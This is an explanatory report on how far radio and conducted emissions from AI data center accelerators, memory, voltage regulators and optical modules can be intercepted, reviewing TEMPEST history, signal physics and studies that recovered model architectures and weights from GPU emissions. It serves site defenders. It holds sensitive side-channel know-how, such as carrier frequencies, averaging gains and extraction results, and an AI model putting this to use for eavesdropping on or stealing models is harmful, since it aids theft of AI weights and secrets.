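# Estimating how far emissions from AI data center halls can be intercepted

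## What interception range means and why a site needs to estimate it

Every computer unintentionally gives off radio waves and electrical disturbances, some of which vary with the data inside the machine. A large data center hall holds thousands of AI accelerators, the processors (mostly GPUs) that train and run AI models. The site owner would like to know what someone beyond the site's fence with a good receiver could learn about the work in the hall, and from how far away. The interception range is the greatest distance at which a specified receiver could extract specified information from these emissions.

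A signal that leaks information in this way is called a compromising emanation. The official US definition, reproduced in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, covers unintentional signals that would disclose the information a piece of equipment handles if someone intercepted and analyzed them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of such emanations.

During the Second World War, a Bell Labs researcher noticed that a distant oscilloscope spiked each time a cipher machine advanced a step, and found that the spikes revealed the text being encrypted. According to *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the US National Security Agency wrote in 1972 and released in 2007, the army warned its commanders and then forgot the problem until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. *Emission Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, recounts that outsiders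 took notice in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck described reconstructing the picture on a computer screen from a distance. The US emission limits remain secret. Two members of Congress, Wyden and Brown (2026), have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the threat.

AI companies have recently taken up this question. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, lists side-channel attacks (attacks that exploit unintended leaks such as these emissions) among the threats to the most capable models. It calls for radio shielding and power conditioning at sites that hold those models' weights, the learned numbers that define a model. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations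 outside classified settings.

Jaikaran and Benson (2026) are less concerned in *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum. They suggest that cloud computing provides protection as a side benefit, because many machines running at once mask each other's signals and because data centers are hardened and stand at a distance. This may well be right, but it depends on distances and signal levels, and the memorandum gives no figures for either. Accelerators that all do the same work at nearly the same time, as they do in much of AI training, may also mask each other less well than servers doing different work.

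### Through the air and along the metal

Radiated emissions travel through the air, while conducted emissions travel along power lines, signal cables, water pipes and any other metal that leaves the building. NSA put the reach of radiated emissions at half a mile or more in some cases and thought conducted emissions might travel a mile or more. Those figures come from the age of teletypewriters and relay-driven cipher machines and should not be applied to GPUs. A site still has one range through the air and a separate one along each conductor that crosses its boundary. Radiated emissions can also become conducted ones. *Emission Security* describes mains wiring that picks up a computer's radio emissions and carries them into neighboring buildings.

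### Detecting a signal and making use of it

Useful reception means receiving a signal well enough to recover the information the eavesdropper wants. An eavesdropper who can tell only that the hall is switched on has probably learned nothing valuable. Emissions can usually be detected from much farther away than they can be usefully received, so confusing the two distances is an easy way to overestimate the interception range.

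Official testers make a similar distinction. Cryptome (1999), a website that publishes government documents, transcribed the released parts of the US test standard TEMPEST/1-92. Under that standard, a tester first looks for "correlated emanations", signals that vary with the sensitive data. Some of these are compromising emanations, and the others are merely "data related", meaning they do not compromise the data. If a correlated signal is weaker than the permitted limit, the tester does not normally have to decide which kind it is.

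Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Kraken*, for which they recorded the radio emissions of a GPU running a language model. They could count the tokens (the word fragments the model produces one after another) by looking at the recording. A statistical test over 300,000 recordings also showed that changing a single weight altered the signal, but such a test does not reveal the weight's value.

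A site survey that finds nothing with a simple scan has not shown that there is nothing to receive. *Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in TEMPEST-Compliant Equipment Design* (Talîmbă-Mengu, Stănculescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectral line that was barely visible in a broad scan but turned out to follow keystrokes once the tester narrowed the band and aligned the recording with them.

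### What has to be stated along with a range

An interception range in meters means little without the receiver used, the information sought and the chance of recovering it. Bell Labs engineers provided all three during the war, when the army demanded proof that emissions could be intercepted. They recorded for an hour with their own equipment in a building about 80 feet (24 m) from a military cipher center, and a few hours later they produced about 75% of the plain text. The range might have been shorter if the army had demanded all of the text or the cipher machine's settings.

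Interception range depends on how many errors an eavesdropper can tolerate and what equipment they can carry. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) identified the layers of AI models from the emissions of a consumer GPU with roughly 87% accuracy at 5 m and 42% at 7 m, and a preliminary trial with a larger antenna worked from over 10 m. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues make the same point about official protection zones, which assume a defined class of receiver and change with the equipment, the sensitivity of the data and the surroundings.

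An experiment shows that the range is at least so many meters with the equipment used, but a site owner needs to know the distance beyond which useful reception is unlikely. Thiergart and colleagues consider adversaries with budgets of up to a billion dollars, who would presumably have better equipment than a university laboratory. In *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), Kuhn proposed calculating how well an eavesdropper could receive the emissions instead of waiting for demonstrations. This means assuming the best antenna the eavesdropper could plausibly hide, the best signal processing, and a quiet part of the radio spectrum. Because noise and wall losses vary from place to place, even this calculation gives a bound that holds only with some probability.

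### Decibels, field strength, noise and the near field

Nearly every quantity in such a calculation is given in decibels (dB), a logarithmic measure of a ratio. A value in decibels is 10·log₁₀ of a ratio of powers or, equivalently, 20·log₁₀ of a ratio of field strengths, so a drop of 20 dB leaves a tenth of the field strength and a hundredth of the power. Losses in decibels add, so if a wall reduces the signal by 10 dB and distance reduces it by 20 dB, the total loss is 30 dB.

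Field strength is the size of the radio signal at a given spot. Engineers measure weak signals in dBµV/m, or decibels relative to one microvolt per meter. The international interference rules that Kuhn discusses limit equipment in the stricter of two classes to 30 dBµV/m at a distance of 10 m, for frequencies from 30 to 230 MHz. That is about 32 microvolts per meter. In free space, field strength falls by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, so a machine at the limit would produce 10 dBµV/m, or about 3 microvolts per meter, at a fence 100 m away.

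The limit is meant to protect radio and television reception, so it should not be read as a security standard. It is set about 20 dB below the signal that broadcasters try to deliver, but an eavesdropper tunes to a quiet frequency and compares the leak with background noise instead. Compliance does cap the strength of the source, so the limit is a starting point for estimating interception range.

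The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the strength of the wanted signal relative to everything else the receiver picks up in the same band. If the signal at the fence is 10 dBµV/m and the noise there is 20 dBµV/m, the SNR is −10 dB, which means the signal has a tenth of the power of the noise. An eavesdropper often cannot recover a signal this weak if it occurs only once. If the signal repeats, however, the eavesdropper can align the repetitions and average them, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise. This improvement is called processing gain, and Kuhn gives it as 10·log₁₀ N for N well-aligned repetitions. A hundred repetitions yield 20 dB and raise the SNR in the example to +10 dB.

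Those 20 dB would also make up for a tenfold increase in distance. Similarly, a 20 dB error in any other term in the calculation, such as noise, walls or antennas, makes the free-space range wrong by a factor of ten. Readers should therefore not expect this kind of estimate to produce a single precise figure.

The rule of 20 dB per tenfold distance holds only in the far field, where the emission travels as an ordinary radio wave. In the near field, close to the source, the strength can fall with the square or the cube of the distance. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues place the boundary at the wavelength divided by 2π, about 0.5 m at 100 MHz and 5 cm at 1 GHz. Applying the far-field rule to measurements from a probe held against a chip would therefore overestimate the signal at a fence.

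A second formula, 2D²/λ, accounts for the size of the source, where D is the source's largest dimension and λ is the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues applied it to a GPU chip 2.5 cm across at a wavelength of 12 cm and got about 1 cm, but they warned that the chip itself may not be what radiates. This warning matters more in a hall than on a laboratory bench. If a one-meter cable were radiating at the same wavelength, the formula would give about 17 m, and a measurement taken in the next aisle would poorly predict the signal's pattern at the fence.

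### What could leak, from the easiest secret to the hardest

The easiest things to learn are whether the machines are working, when a job starts and stops, and how heavy the load is. The token count that Horvath and colleagues read from their recordings is one example of this activity-level information. Such information changes slowly and appears as large swings in the signal, so a poor SNR may be enough to recover it. Leaking it can still do harm, since a competitor or a foreign government might pay to know when a large training run began.

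A model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, comes next. To recover it, the eavesdropper has to follow the order and duration of operations within a single pass through the model, which requires a cleaner signal. He can tolerate some mistakes, though, and because many models follow published designs, he often only needs to recognize which design the model uses. In a 2026 review of the field on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Adnan Siraj Rakin counts architecture among the things side channels have repeatedly revealed.

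Recovering a cryptographic key takes a more detailed signal than recovering a model's architecture, because the signal has to reveal the values in a calculation as well as its timing, and a key with many wrong digits is useless. But keys are short, and machines use them repeatedly, so an attacker can average the signal over many uses. Kuhn mentions an experiment that recovered values from the core step of public-key encryption in a closed server 5 m away. Some of the architecture results reach no farther than that, so the order of these two secrets is less certain than the rest of the ranking and will depend on the hardware. Keys may also matter more to a defender than their size suggests. If a site encrypts its weights in storage and in transit, a key of a few hundred bits is worth as much as the whole model to anyone who can also get the encrypted copy.

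Weights are the hardest information to recover. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 billion bits, and the largest models have many times more. Horvath and colleagues could narrow down individual weights using two million recordings taken from 1 m away through glass, but they had to assume they already knew the neighboring weights. They describe exploitation at such distances as "not yet practical". Rakin judges that no existing side channel can predictably recover weights at the scale of billions.

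This is not completely reassuring, because many companies adapt a public model by changing a small share of its weights, and a thief would need only that share. Rakin also points out that a thief may be content with a model that behaves like the original, and that rough facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, could help produce one. Still, giving a range for "the model" is close to meaningless without specifying whether that means the architecture or the weights.

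### From the range to the fence

The controlled distance is the distance from the equipment within which the site owner can keep out or find an eavesdropper. US policy uses the related term "inspectable space" for the volume around the equipment. If the interception range for a given secret is shorter than the controlled distance, an eavesdropper can't stay within range undisturbed. If it is longer, the owner has to control more ground or shorten the range with shielding and filters. This applies to unintended leakage. *Emission Security* raises the possibility of software that deliberately shapes a machine's emissions, which would extend the range.

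Owners have often sized the controlled zone by the land available rather than by an estimate of interception range. In the early 1950s US signals intelligence sites had to control a zone of 200 feet (61 m) around their cipher centers, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or obtain a waiver. NSA later admitted that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain, and nobody had hard evidence that interception beyond it was impractical. The zone also didn't keep people out. In 1962 an officer in Japan inspecting the 200 feet around his center found a concealed antenna at a hospital across the street, perhaps 100 feet away. The antenna had disappeared by the next day.

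## What accelerators, switches and power converters emit

Any estimate of interception range starts with the strength and frequency of the signal at its source, which vary widely within a data center hall. Power converters switch a few hundred thousand times a second, while the electronics at the end of an optical link run at more than ten billion cycles a second. Each component draws a changing current as it works, which produces an electromagnetic field. The components differ in how closely that field follows the computation and how fast it weakens with distance.

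### How a computation gets onto a radio signal

Circuits that switch at irregular times emit broadband pulses, short bursts whose energy covers a wide range of frequencies. Thousands of these together resemble noise. A clock, or anything else that repeats at a fixed rate, emits a steady signal called a carrier. Because digital clocks have sharp edges, they also produce harmonics, which are further carriers at two, three or more times the clock frequency. Carriers are usually the greater worry at a distance, since a receiver can tune to a narrow band around one and exclude most of the noise.

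A carrier alone reveals little except that the machine is on. It leaks information when the computation makes it stronger or weaker, which is amplitude modulation, as in AM radio. Consider the clock that times a computer's main memory. While a program reads heavily from memory, the clock drives current through many wires and its emission is strong. When the program works from the small cache on the processor instead, less current flows and the emission weakens. The signal is roughly

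s(t) = [1 + m(t)] · cos(2πf_c·t)

where f_c is the clock frequency and m(t) follows the memory activity. If that activity alternates f_a times a second, the spectrum shows the carrier at f_c and weaker signals, called sidebands, at f_c − f_a and f_c + f_a.

Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, turned this into a test that defenders can run on their own machines. Their program alternated between main memory and cache about 43,300 times a second, which produced sidebands 43.3 kHz on either side of a carrier near 1.02 MHz. When they changed the rate in steps of 0.5 kHz, the program's sidebands moved by the same amount, while radio stations and the computer's unrelated signals did not move. A desktop and three laptops emitted thousands of periodic signals, but only a few responded to the program, and the strongest of those came from voltage regulators, memory refresh and memory clocks.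 Prvulovic, Zajić and colleagues (2017), in *A Method for Finding Frequency-modulated and Amplitude-modulated Electromagnetic Emanations in Computer Systems*, automated the search and extended it to frequency modulation, in which activity shifts the carrier's frequency rather than its strength.

Interference rules cap the emission at any single frequency above 30 MHz, so designers almost always sweep a fast clock's frequency back and forth over a small range, a technique called spread-spectrum clocking. A 333 MHz memory clock might sweep between 332 and 333 MHz every 100 microseconds. In *Graphics Peeping Unit*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the memory clocks of consumer GPUs spread over at least 4 MHz, as a comb of at least 121 spectral lines about 30 kHz apart. If the lines shared the power equally, each would be about 21 dB weaker than the unspread clock signal.

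The total power stays the same, however, and memory activity strengthens or weakens all the lines at once, so each line carries a copy of the information. A receiver that follows the sweep can recover the carrier's full strength, which is why Callan and colleagues conclude that a predictable sweep does not reduce leakage. A defender who measures only the tallest peak on a spectrum analyzer could underestimate the source by roughly 20 dB.

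### Accelerator cores and memory

The current in an accelerator's cores depends on how many transistors change state in each clock cycle, which depends partly on the numbers the cores are multiplying. This makes the cores the most revealing source in the hall, at least from very close up. Horvath and colleagues held a probe near the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board whose GPU cores they ran at 920 MHz. Averaging the signal over three to five clock cycles made the leak clearer. They attribute this partly to the GPU's scheduler, which does not always run a given operation in the same cycle.

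The core clock seems to be much harder to pick up from farther away. Zhan and colleagues could hardly find it on any of six consumer cards from Nvidia and AMD. Callan's group found weak signals at the clock frequencies of ordinary processors, but they did not vary with what the processor was doing.

Memory clocks are easier to receive. On the six consumer cards, they ran between 400 MHz and 7.5 GHz, depending on the card and its load. The host servers' main memory also emits. *RAMBO* (2024), a study of deliberate signaling through memory, gives a frequency of 1.6 GHz for the common DDR4-3200 type, with harmonics at 3.2 and 4.8 GHz.

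A graphics card lowers its memory clock under light load, so the signal at any one frequency appears and disappears as the load changes. Zhan and colleagues tried to prevent this by fixing three Nvidia cards at their highest performance level. The switching stopped, but a new carrier appeared at one eighth of the memory's data rate, and its strength followed the memory traffic in finer detail than the switching had. An accelerator in a training hall spends most of its time near full load, so it probably behaves more like the fixed cards than like cards that keep changing speed.

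Researchers do not always know which part of a GPU produces the signal they receive. Xiao and colleagues picked up signals between 5 and 6 GHz from five cards whose memory clocks all ran above 6 GHz. They attribute these signals to memory access starting and stopping abruptly, which spreads energy to either side of each spectral line of the clock. In their model, though, the spread signal weakens in inverse proportion to its distance in frequency from the clock, so it would be 60 dB weaker a gigahertz away than a megahertz away. Some other circuit on the card may well be contributing, and a defender who shields or filters the wrong circuit would achieve little.

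Memory also emits at much lower frequencies. Memory cells lose their charge, so the controller sends a refresh command about every 7.8 microseconds, which produces carriers at 128 kHz and its multiples. This signal is strongest when the memory is idle, because heavy traffic delays the refresh commands and makes their timing irregular. Callan and colleagues think that randomizing the timing would largely eliminate the leak without violating the memory standards.

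### Voltage regulators, power supplies and busbars

A processor runs at about 1 volt, but the board around it supplies 12 volts or more. A voltage regulator lowers the voltage by connecting and disconnecting the supply several hundred thousand times a second. When the processor draws more current, the regulator keeps the supply connected for a larger share of each cycle, which changes the strength of the carrier and all its harmonics. Callan and colleagues report that most regulators switch at 200 to 500 kHz. Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues, who studied laptops in *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers* (2020), give a range of 250 kHz to 1 MHz.

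The laptops leaked so clearly because their regulators skip cycles when the processor is idle. After the researchers switched off the power-saving modes, the carrier stayed strong whatever the program did. A permanently busy accelerator therefore probably lacks this on-and-off signal but still leaks a fainter one through its regulators. Callan's group disabled frequency scaling wherever possible and kept the processor close to fully loaded, and they could still see the regulators respond to the type of work.

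Many boards have separate regulators for the cores, the memory and the memory controller, each running at its own frequency. In the desktop that Callan's group tested, the memory's regulator ran at 315 kHz and responded to memory traffic, while the cores' regulator responded to work on the chip. An eavesdropper close enough to receive both signals could track the power use of the memory and the cores separately.

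An accelerator running at 2 GHz completes 4,000 clock cycles during one cycle of a 500 kHz regulator, so the regulator's carrier can show a layer of a model starting or a job stopping, but not individual multiplications. Regulators built into the processor package are faster, and Callan and colleagues cite one that switches at 140 MHz. Its currents are smaller and take shorter paths, which reduces the emission, but its higher frequency radiates better and follows the load more closely.

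Rack power supplies, which turn mains electricity into direct current at around 50 volts, also work by switching, typically at about a hundred kilohertz. Their large capacitors smooth out quick changes in load, so their emissions should follow slow swings such as the start of a training run. The busbar, the metal bar that distributes this current down the rack, does not switch. It carries the rack's total current, which is 2,000 amperes for a rack drawing 100 kW at 50 volts, plus any ripple left by the converters. The outgoing and returning currents run close together, so their fields largely cancel. The power supplies and busbar probably matter more for what they put onto the building's wiring than for what they send through the air.

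### Copper links, switches and optical modules

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), says that AI data centers usually join the accelerators within a rack by very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink, and join the racks by a network such as InfiniBand. Over short distances these links are often copper. A copper link sends each signal down a pair of wires as two opposite voltages, so the two fields cancel. Any imbalance between the wires leaves some current flowing the same way in both, and this common-mode current radiates.

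Links of this kind generally scramble their data, and many send filler when idle. Their emissions should therefore look like broadband noise, perhaps with a few narrow lines related to the clock, and reveal little about the data. The timing of the traffic is harder to hide. Guo and Tomlinson note that training produces bursts of traffic as accelerators exchange results, and these bursts could change the power that switches and network cards draw. *What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026) is about recognizing network behavior from a network card's emissions, so defenders should not assume that networking equipment leaks nothing.

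An optical fiber carries light and emits no radio signal, but the module at each end contains electronics that convert between light and electrical signals. Zhang, Soleiman Meiguni and colleagues (2020), in *System-Level EMI of an Artificial Router System With Multiple Radiators*, studied an internet router with more than 400 of these modules and took them to be its dominant source of emissions at about 10.31 GHz, the symbol rate of one 10-gigabit Ethernet lane. The signal escapes because of unbalanced wire pairs and poor contact between the module, the metal cage that holds it and the router's chassis.

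The team also calculated that if all the modules radiated in phase, the peak field would grow by 20·log₁₀ N decibels for N modules, or 52 dB for 400 of them. In the real router, the modules on each card had random phases, and restarting the router did not change them. With random phases, the average peak field grows by only 10·log₁₀ N decibels, or 26 dB for 400 modules. Zhang and colleagues confirmed both patterns with an artificial router made of small antennas.

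The optical modules may be among the easiest parts of a hall to detect but among the least useful to an eavesdropper. In *Analysis on Extraction of Potential Radiated Emission Limit line*, a related study of data center equipment between 10 and 40 GHz, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this signal as narrowband, less than 1 MHz wide. A narrow line at the symbol rate may be present regardless of what the link is carrying. Both teams measured the signal's strength but did not investigate whether it varied with the traffic.

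### Where the near field ends

Frequency determines how quickly each of these signals weakens with distance. The near-field boundary for a small source, λ/2π, is about 48 m divided by the frequency in megahertz, which gives about 1 cm at 5 GHz, 48 m at 1 MHz and 95 m at 500 kHz. A memory clock's signal therefore reaches its far field inside the server, but a power converter's carrier may still be in its near field at the fence.

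| Source | Frequency | What changes the signal | Near-field boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory refresh | 128 kHz and multiples | Memory traffic, which weakens it | 373 m at 128 kHz |
| Voltage regulator on the board | 200 kHz to 1 MHz | Current drawn by the chip | 239 m to 48 m |
| Voltage regulator in the package | 140 MHz | Current drawn by part of the chip | 34 cm |
| Main memory clock | 333 MHz to 1.6 GHz | Memory traffic | 14 cm to 3 cm |
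| Consumer GPU memory clock | 400 MHz to 7.5 GHz | Load level and memory traffic | 12 cm to 6 mm |
| GPU core clock (Jetson board) | 920 MHz | Values in the calculation | 5 cm |
| Optical module electronics | 10.31 GHz | Unknown | 5 mm |

Inside the near field, the magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance, or 60 dB for each tenfold increase. Suppose a defender measures the field of a 500 kHz regulator from 1 m away and wants to estimate it at a fence 50 m away. The far-field rule gives a loss of 34 dB, but the actual loss is about 102 dB. If the signal was 40 dB above the noise at 1 m, it would fall to the noise level in less than 5 m, whereas the far-field rule would put that point at 100 m. The regulator's direct field at its switching frequency is therefore close to negligible for an eavesdropper beyond the fence.

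This could be too optimistic for two reasons. First, the cube law assumes that the source is small compared with the distance. The field around a long pair of conductors, such as a busbar run or a power feed along the hall, falls only with the square of the distance until the eavesdropper is far away compared with the conductors' length. Second, the regulator's harmonics leave the near field at much shorter distances than the 500 kHz carrier. A 30 MHz harmonic leaves it at 1.6 m, and by 50 m it has lost about 60 dB less than the carrier. A harmonic that looks insignificant next to the board could therefore be the strongest part of the signal at the fence.

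### What the interference rules limit

Nearly all equipment in a hall has passed an interference test. The main international standard is CISPR 32, which replaced CISPR 22, and the US equivalent is Part 15 of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules. Both set looser limits for Class A equipment, which includes most data center hardware, than for Class B equipment, which is suitable for homes.

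The limit of 30 dBµV/m at 10 m in the earlier example is the CISPR 22 value for Class B equipment up to 230 MHz. From 230 MHz to 1 GHz, the limit is 37 dBµV/m. The Class A limits are 10 dB higher, at 40 and 47 dBµV/m. At the frequencies of GPU memory clocks and optical modules, the FCC limits at 3 m are 60 dBµV/m for Class A and 54 dBµV/m for Class B.

Kuhn calls these limits "entirely unsuited" as a measure of leakage. One reason is that they don't cover all the relevant frequencies. Below 30 MHz, CISPR 22 limits only emissions conducted along power and communications cables, so it does not limit the magnetic field of a voltage regulator at its switching frequency. The limits in CISPR 32 end at 6 GHz, below the 10.31 GHz at which the optical modules emit, although the FCC's measurements extend to 40 GHz.

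The test method also doesn't measure whether an emission carries information. Below 1 GHz, the test receiver uses a quasi-peak detector, whose output rises within about a millisecond and takes about half a second to fall. Engineers designed it to estimate how much the interference would annoy someone listening to a radio. It smooths out the rapid changes in strength that carry information, so a clock signal of constant strength can get the same reading as one whose strength follows every burst of memory traffic.

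Finally, the tests apply to individual products, so nobody has to test a whole hall of compliant machines. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standards contain no detailed guidance for equipment with many separate radiators, and that manufacturers often cannot test a fully loaded system. Peng and colleagues simulated a router with up to 15 line cards, the boards that hold the optical modules. The average field strengths at the three frequencies they modeled were between 62 and 74 dBµV/m, above the FCC's limit of 60.

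### From graphics cards to server accelerators

Most figures for information-carrying emissions come from laptops, desktops, consumer graphics cards and one small development board. Server accelerators differ from these in ways that could make their emissions weaker or stronger.

The biggest difference between consumer graphics cards and AI accelerators is probably the memory. On a consumer card, the memory chips sit around the GPU and connect to it through centimeters of wiring on the board. Guo and Tomlinson describe how AI accelerators instead use high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. These connections are only millimeters long, and short conductors are poor antennas, so the memory clock, the most useful signal from a graphics card, may be far weaker in a data center.

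Metal enclosures should help too, though perhaps less than hoped. Zhan and colleagues compared a desktop case with a translucent side panel to an all-metal one. The metal case weakened the signal in some directions, but in others they could still pick it up from several meters away. Servers also have openings for air and cables, and the router's optical modules leaked through imperfect joints in their metalwork.

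But a large accelerator can draw around a kilowatt, several times as much as the consumer cards in these experiments, so its regulators switch much larger currents. A rack may hold dozens of accelerators. Low-frequency fields weaken steeply with distance, which limits how much these currents add to the emissions that escape through the air, but the harmonics and the wiring could still carry some of the extra power out of the hall.

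Measurements could settle which effect is stronger, but published ones linking a server-class accelerator's emissions to its workload are hard to find, if they exist at all. Studies of whole installations deal with interference instead. *Estimating Electromagnetic Emissions from a Site Installation with Multiple Racks* (Sun et al., 2021) predicts a data center's total emissions by modeling a few representative racks, including how neighboring racks scatter the signal. This method could estimate how strong a hall's emissions are, but not how much of that strength varies with the data being processed.

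A site owner could fill the gap by running an alternating workload on one rack, as Callan and colleagues did on a desktop, and looking for sidebands that shift with the alternation frequency. Until someone does this, figures from consumer cards are only a stand-in and could easily be wrong by 20 dB in either direction.

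## What has been received from GPUs, and from how far

Researchers have recovered information about AI models from GPU emissions in only a few published experiments. The longest distance with a reported accuracy in the main studies is 7 m, where the method mostly failed. The range also depends heavily on what the eavesdropper wants to recover. Two teams have recovered a model's architecture from a few meters away, but researchers have so far needed a probe at the chip to recover weights.

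### A sensor on the power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a graphics card's power cable and reconstructed the neural network running on the card. A GPU runs a network one step at a time, and its cores must all finish a step before any can start the next. The current therefore drops sharply for a moment between steps, which marks where each one begins and ends. Different kinds of step also draw current in different patterns. The team trained a classifier on recordings of 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. On an Nvidia Titan V, it identified the kind of step correctly for 96.8% of the samples in the signal and got the whole sequence right for 40 of the 64 networks.

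The 96.8% figure is high partly because about three quarters of the samples came from convolutions, the long filtering steps that dominate image-recognition networks and are easy to recognize. When the classifier labeled a sample as average pooling, a short and rare step, it was right only 37% of the time. The signal varied with the kind of operation rather than the numbers involved, so it revealed the network's architecture but none of its weights.

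The field around a cable weakens too quickly for this method to work from beyond a fence. It is a greater risk during maintenance, when someone with a few minutes' access to a server might leave a sensor behind.

### Across the room

In 2022, two studies by overlapping teams from several American universities placed the receiver across the room instead of at the cable. Zhan and colleagues tested six consumer cards with a directional antenna and a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that leaves most of the processing to a computer. They counted a signal as received if its SNR was at least 7 dB after processing. When the computer's case had a translucent side panel, they received signals from every card at more than 3 m in almost every direction. They received some cards' signals at 6 m, the most their office allowed, so the true range could be longer. A 15 cm plaster wall weakened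 the signal by at most 1.3 dB, and a concrete wall of about the same thickness weakened it by 4.3 to 8.6 dB.

The team then tried to identify which of 50 websites a user had opened. From 6 m away, they succeeded 93.2% of the time with an Nvidia GTX 1650 in the translucent case and 78.3% of the time with an AMD RX 580 in an all-metal case. Random guessing would have succeeded 2% of the time. The user visited only sites on the list, which made identification easier. The equivalent in a data center might be recognizing which of a few known jobs an accelerator is running.

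The GTX 1650 was harder to read from 1 m, where accuracy was about 84%, than from 6 m. Zhan and colleagues suspect that another component on the card causes interference that does not carry far. A site survey taken close to the racks could be misleading for the same reason.

In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues applied the method to neural networks. They placed an antenna 2 m from a computer with an Nvidia RTX 2080, first in the open and then behind a 16 cm drywall partition, and recorded a carrier whose strength follows memory traffic. Long-running layers produced distinctive shapes in the signal that the researchers could recognize by eye. Short ones, such as pooling and activation layers, were nearly invisible, so they inferred them from the neighboring layers. For example, if one convolution took half as long as the one before it, a pooling layer had probably shrunk the data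 in between.

The length of a layer's signal also indicated its settings. In one case, the signal lasted about 14,200 samples for a layer with 32 filters of size 3×3, and about 64,900 for the same layer with 5×5 filters. Other combinations of settings produced signals of nearly equal length, and the researchers would have needed several recordings to tell them apart. When the network processed very small images, they could not distinguish its layers.

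Liang and colleagues describe their range as several meters, but they tested only at 2 m and gave no accuracy figure. Their result shows that information about a model's architecture can reach the next office, but not how reliably an eavesdropper could extract it there.

### ModelSpy

The most thorough range measurements come from ModelSpy, a system Xiao and colleagues presented in 2026. It uses a neural network, rather than a person reading the signal by eye, to label each moment of the signal with a type of layer and then estimate the layer's settings, such as filter size. The team tested it on five consumer cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series with 2,820 architectures, including variants of image classifiers such as VGG and ResNet and of the language model BERT.

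They ran 141,000 inference trials, each a run of a model on some input. They recorded radio signals in 26,000 trials and used Nvidia's profiling software to log memory activity inside the GPU in the other 115,000. These logs resemble the radio signal and are much easier to collect and label, so the researchers trained ModelSpy on them first and then refined it with half of the radio recordings. They tested it on the other half, which came from 260 architectures that were not in its training data.

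With the antenna 1 m away, ModelSpy identified the correct layer type in 97.6% of time steps and estimated 94.0% of the settings correctly, averaged over the five cards. The first figure counts time steps rather than layers, so layers that run longer again weigh more. A stricter measure divides the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the recovered layer sequence by the sequence's true length. This averaged 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers, and rose to 0.20 for the 101-layer version of ResNet.

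Such mistakes may not matter much to a thief. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image classifiers from the recovered architectures and trained them on the same data as the originals, and the copies' accuracy was within about one percentage point of the originals'. ModelSpy does not recover weights, though, so a thief would still have to train the model.

The team measured the effect of distance with one card, an RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 test architectures:

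- At 5 m, ModelSpy labeled 86.7% of the time steps correctly and estimated 81.7% of the settings correctly.
- At 7 m, it labeled only 42.3% of the time steps correctly.

Xiao and colleagues put the working distance at 6 m, but that limit depends on the receiver as much as on the GPU. In open air, moving from 5 m to 7 m weakens a signal by only about 3 dB, yet it cut the accuracy in half. An antenna with 3 dB more gain might therefore work as well at 7 m as the original did at 5 m. In a preliminary trial with a parabolic antenna, the method worked from over 10 m, but the researchers did not report an accuracy or a maximum distance.

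Walls made little difference. ModelSpy labeled 97.1% of the time steps correctly with a clear line of sight and about 96% through wood, glass or concrete. Its accuracy on layer settings fell from 88.4% to 85.7% behind concrete. However, these tests seem to have been run from about 1 m, where the signal was strong enough to lose a few decibels with little effect. The same wall would matter much more near the limit of the range. A wall that weakens the signal by 6 dB would cut a 6 m range to about 3 m.

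The team also tested interference from a Wi-Fi access point on a channel close to the frequency they were monitoring. With the access point 1 m from the computer and a nearby device downloading through it, the share of correctly labeled time steps fell from 97.1% to 88.4%. With the access point 2 m away, the share was 96.6%. This is a mild test because the receiver can filter out much of the signal from a neighboring channel, whereas other GPUs of the same type would emit in the same band as the target.

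Some of ModelSpy's range came from better software. Xiao and colleagues retrained the method that Maia and colleagues had developed for the power cable and ran it on the same radio recordings. The older method labeled 87.1% of the time steps correctly, compared with 97.6% for ModelSpy, and its layer sequences needed more than three times as many corrections. Better software could therefore extend the range a defender measures today, even with the same antenna and GPU.

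### Recovering weights

To recover a weight, an eavesdropper needs a signal that varies with the numbers in the calculation. The usual method is to guess a weight, predict how the power use would vary over many known inputs if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with recordings. The correct guess should match best, but a single weight has so small an effect that identifying the best match may take millions of recordings.

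In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU in this way. They opened two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, and placed a probe close to the chip. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had an identical board to practice on. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI hardware, they collected about 15 million recordings from the Jetson Nano over 10 days. The Orin Nano took one day. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

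After the recording, the analysis took five or six minutes per weight. At six minutes each, one computer would need about 11,000 years to analyze a billion weights. The work can easily be split among many computers, so a rich attacker could still try to recover a valuable part of a model.

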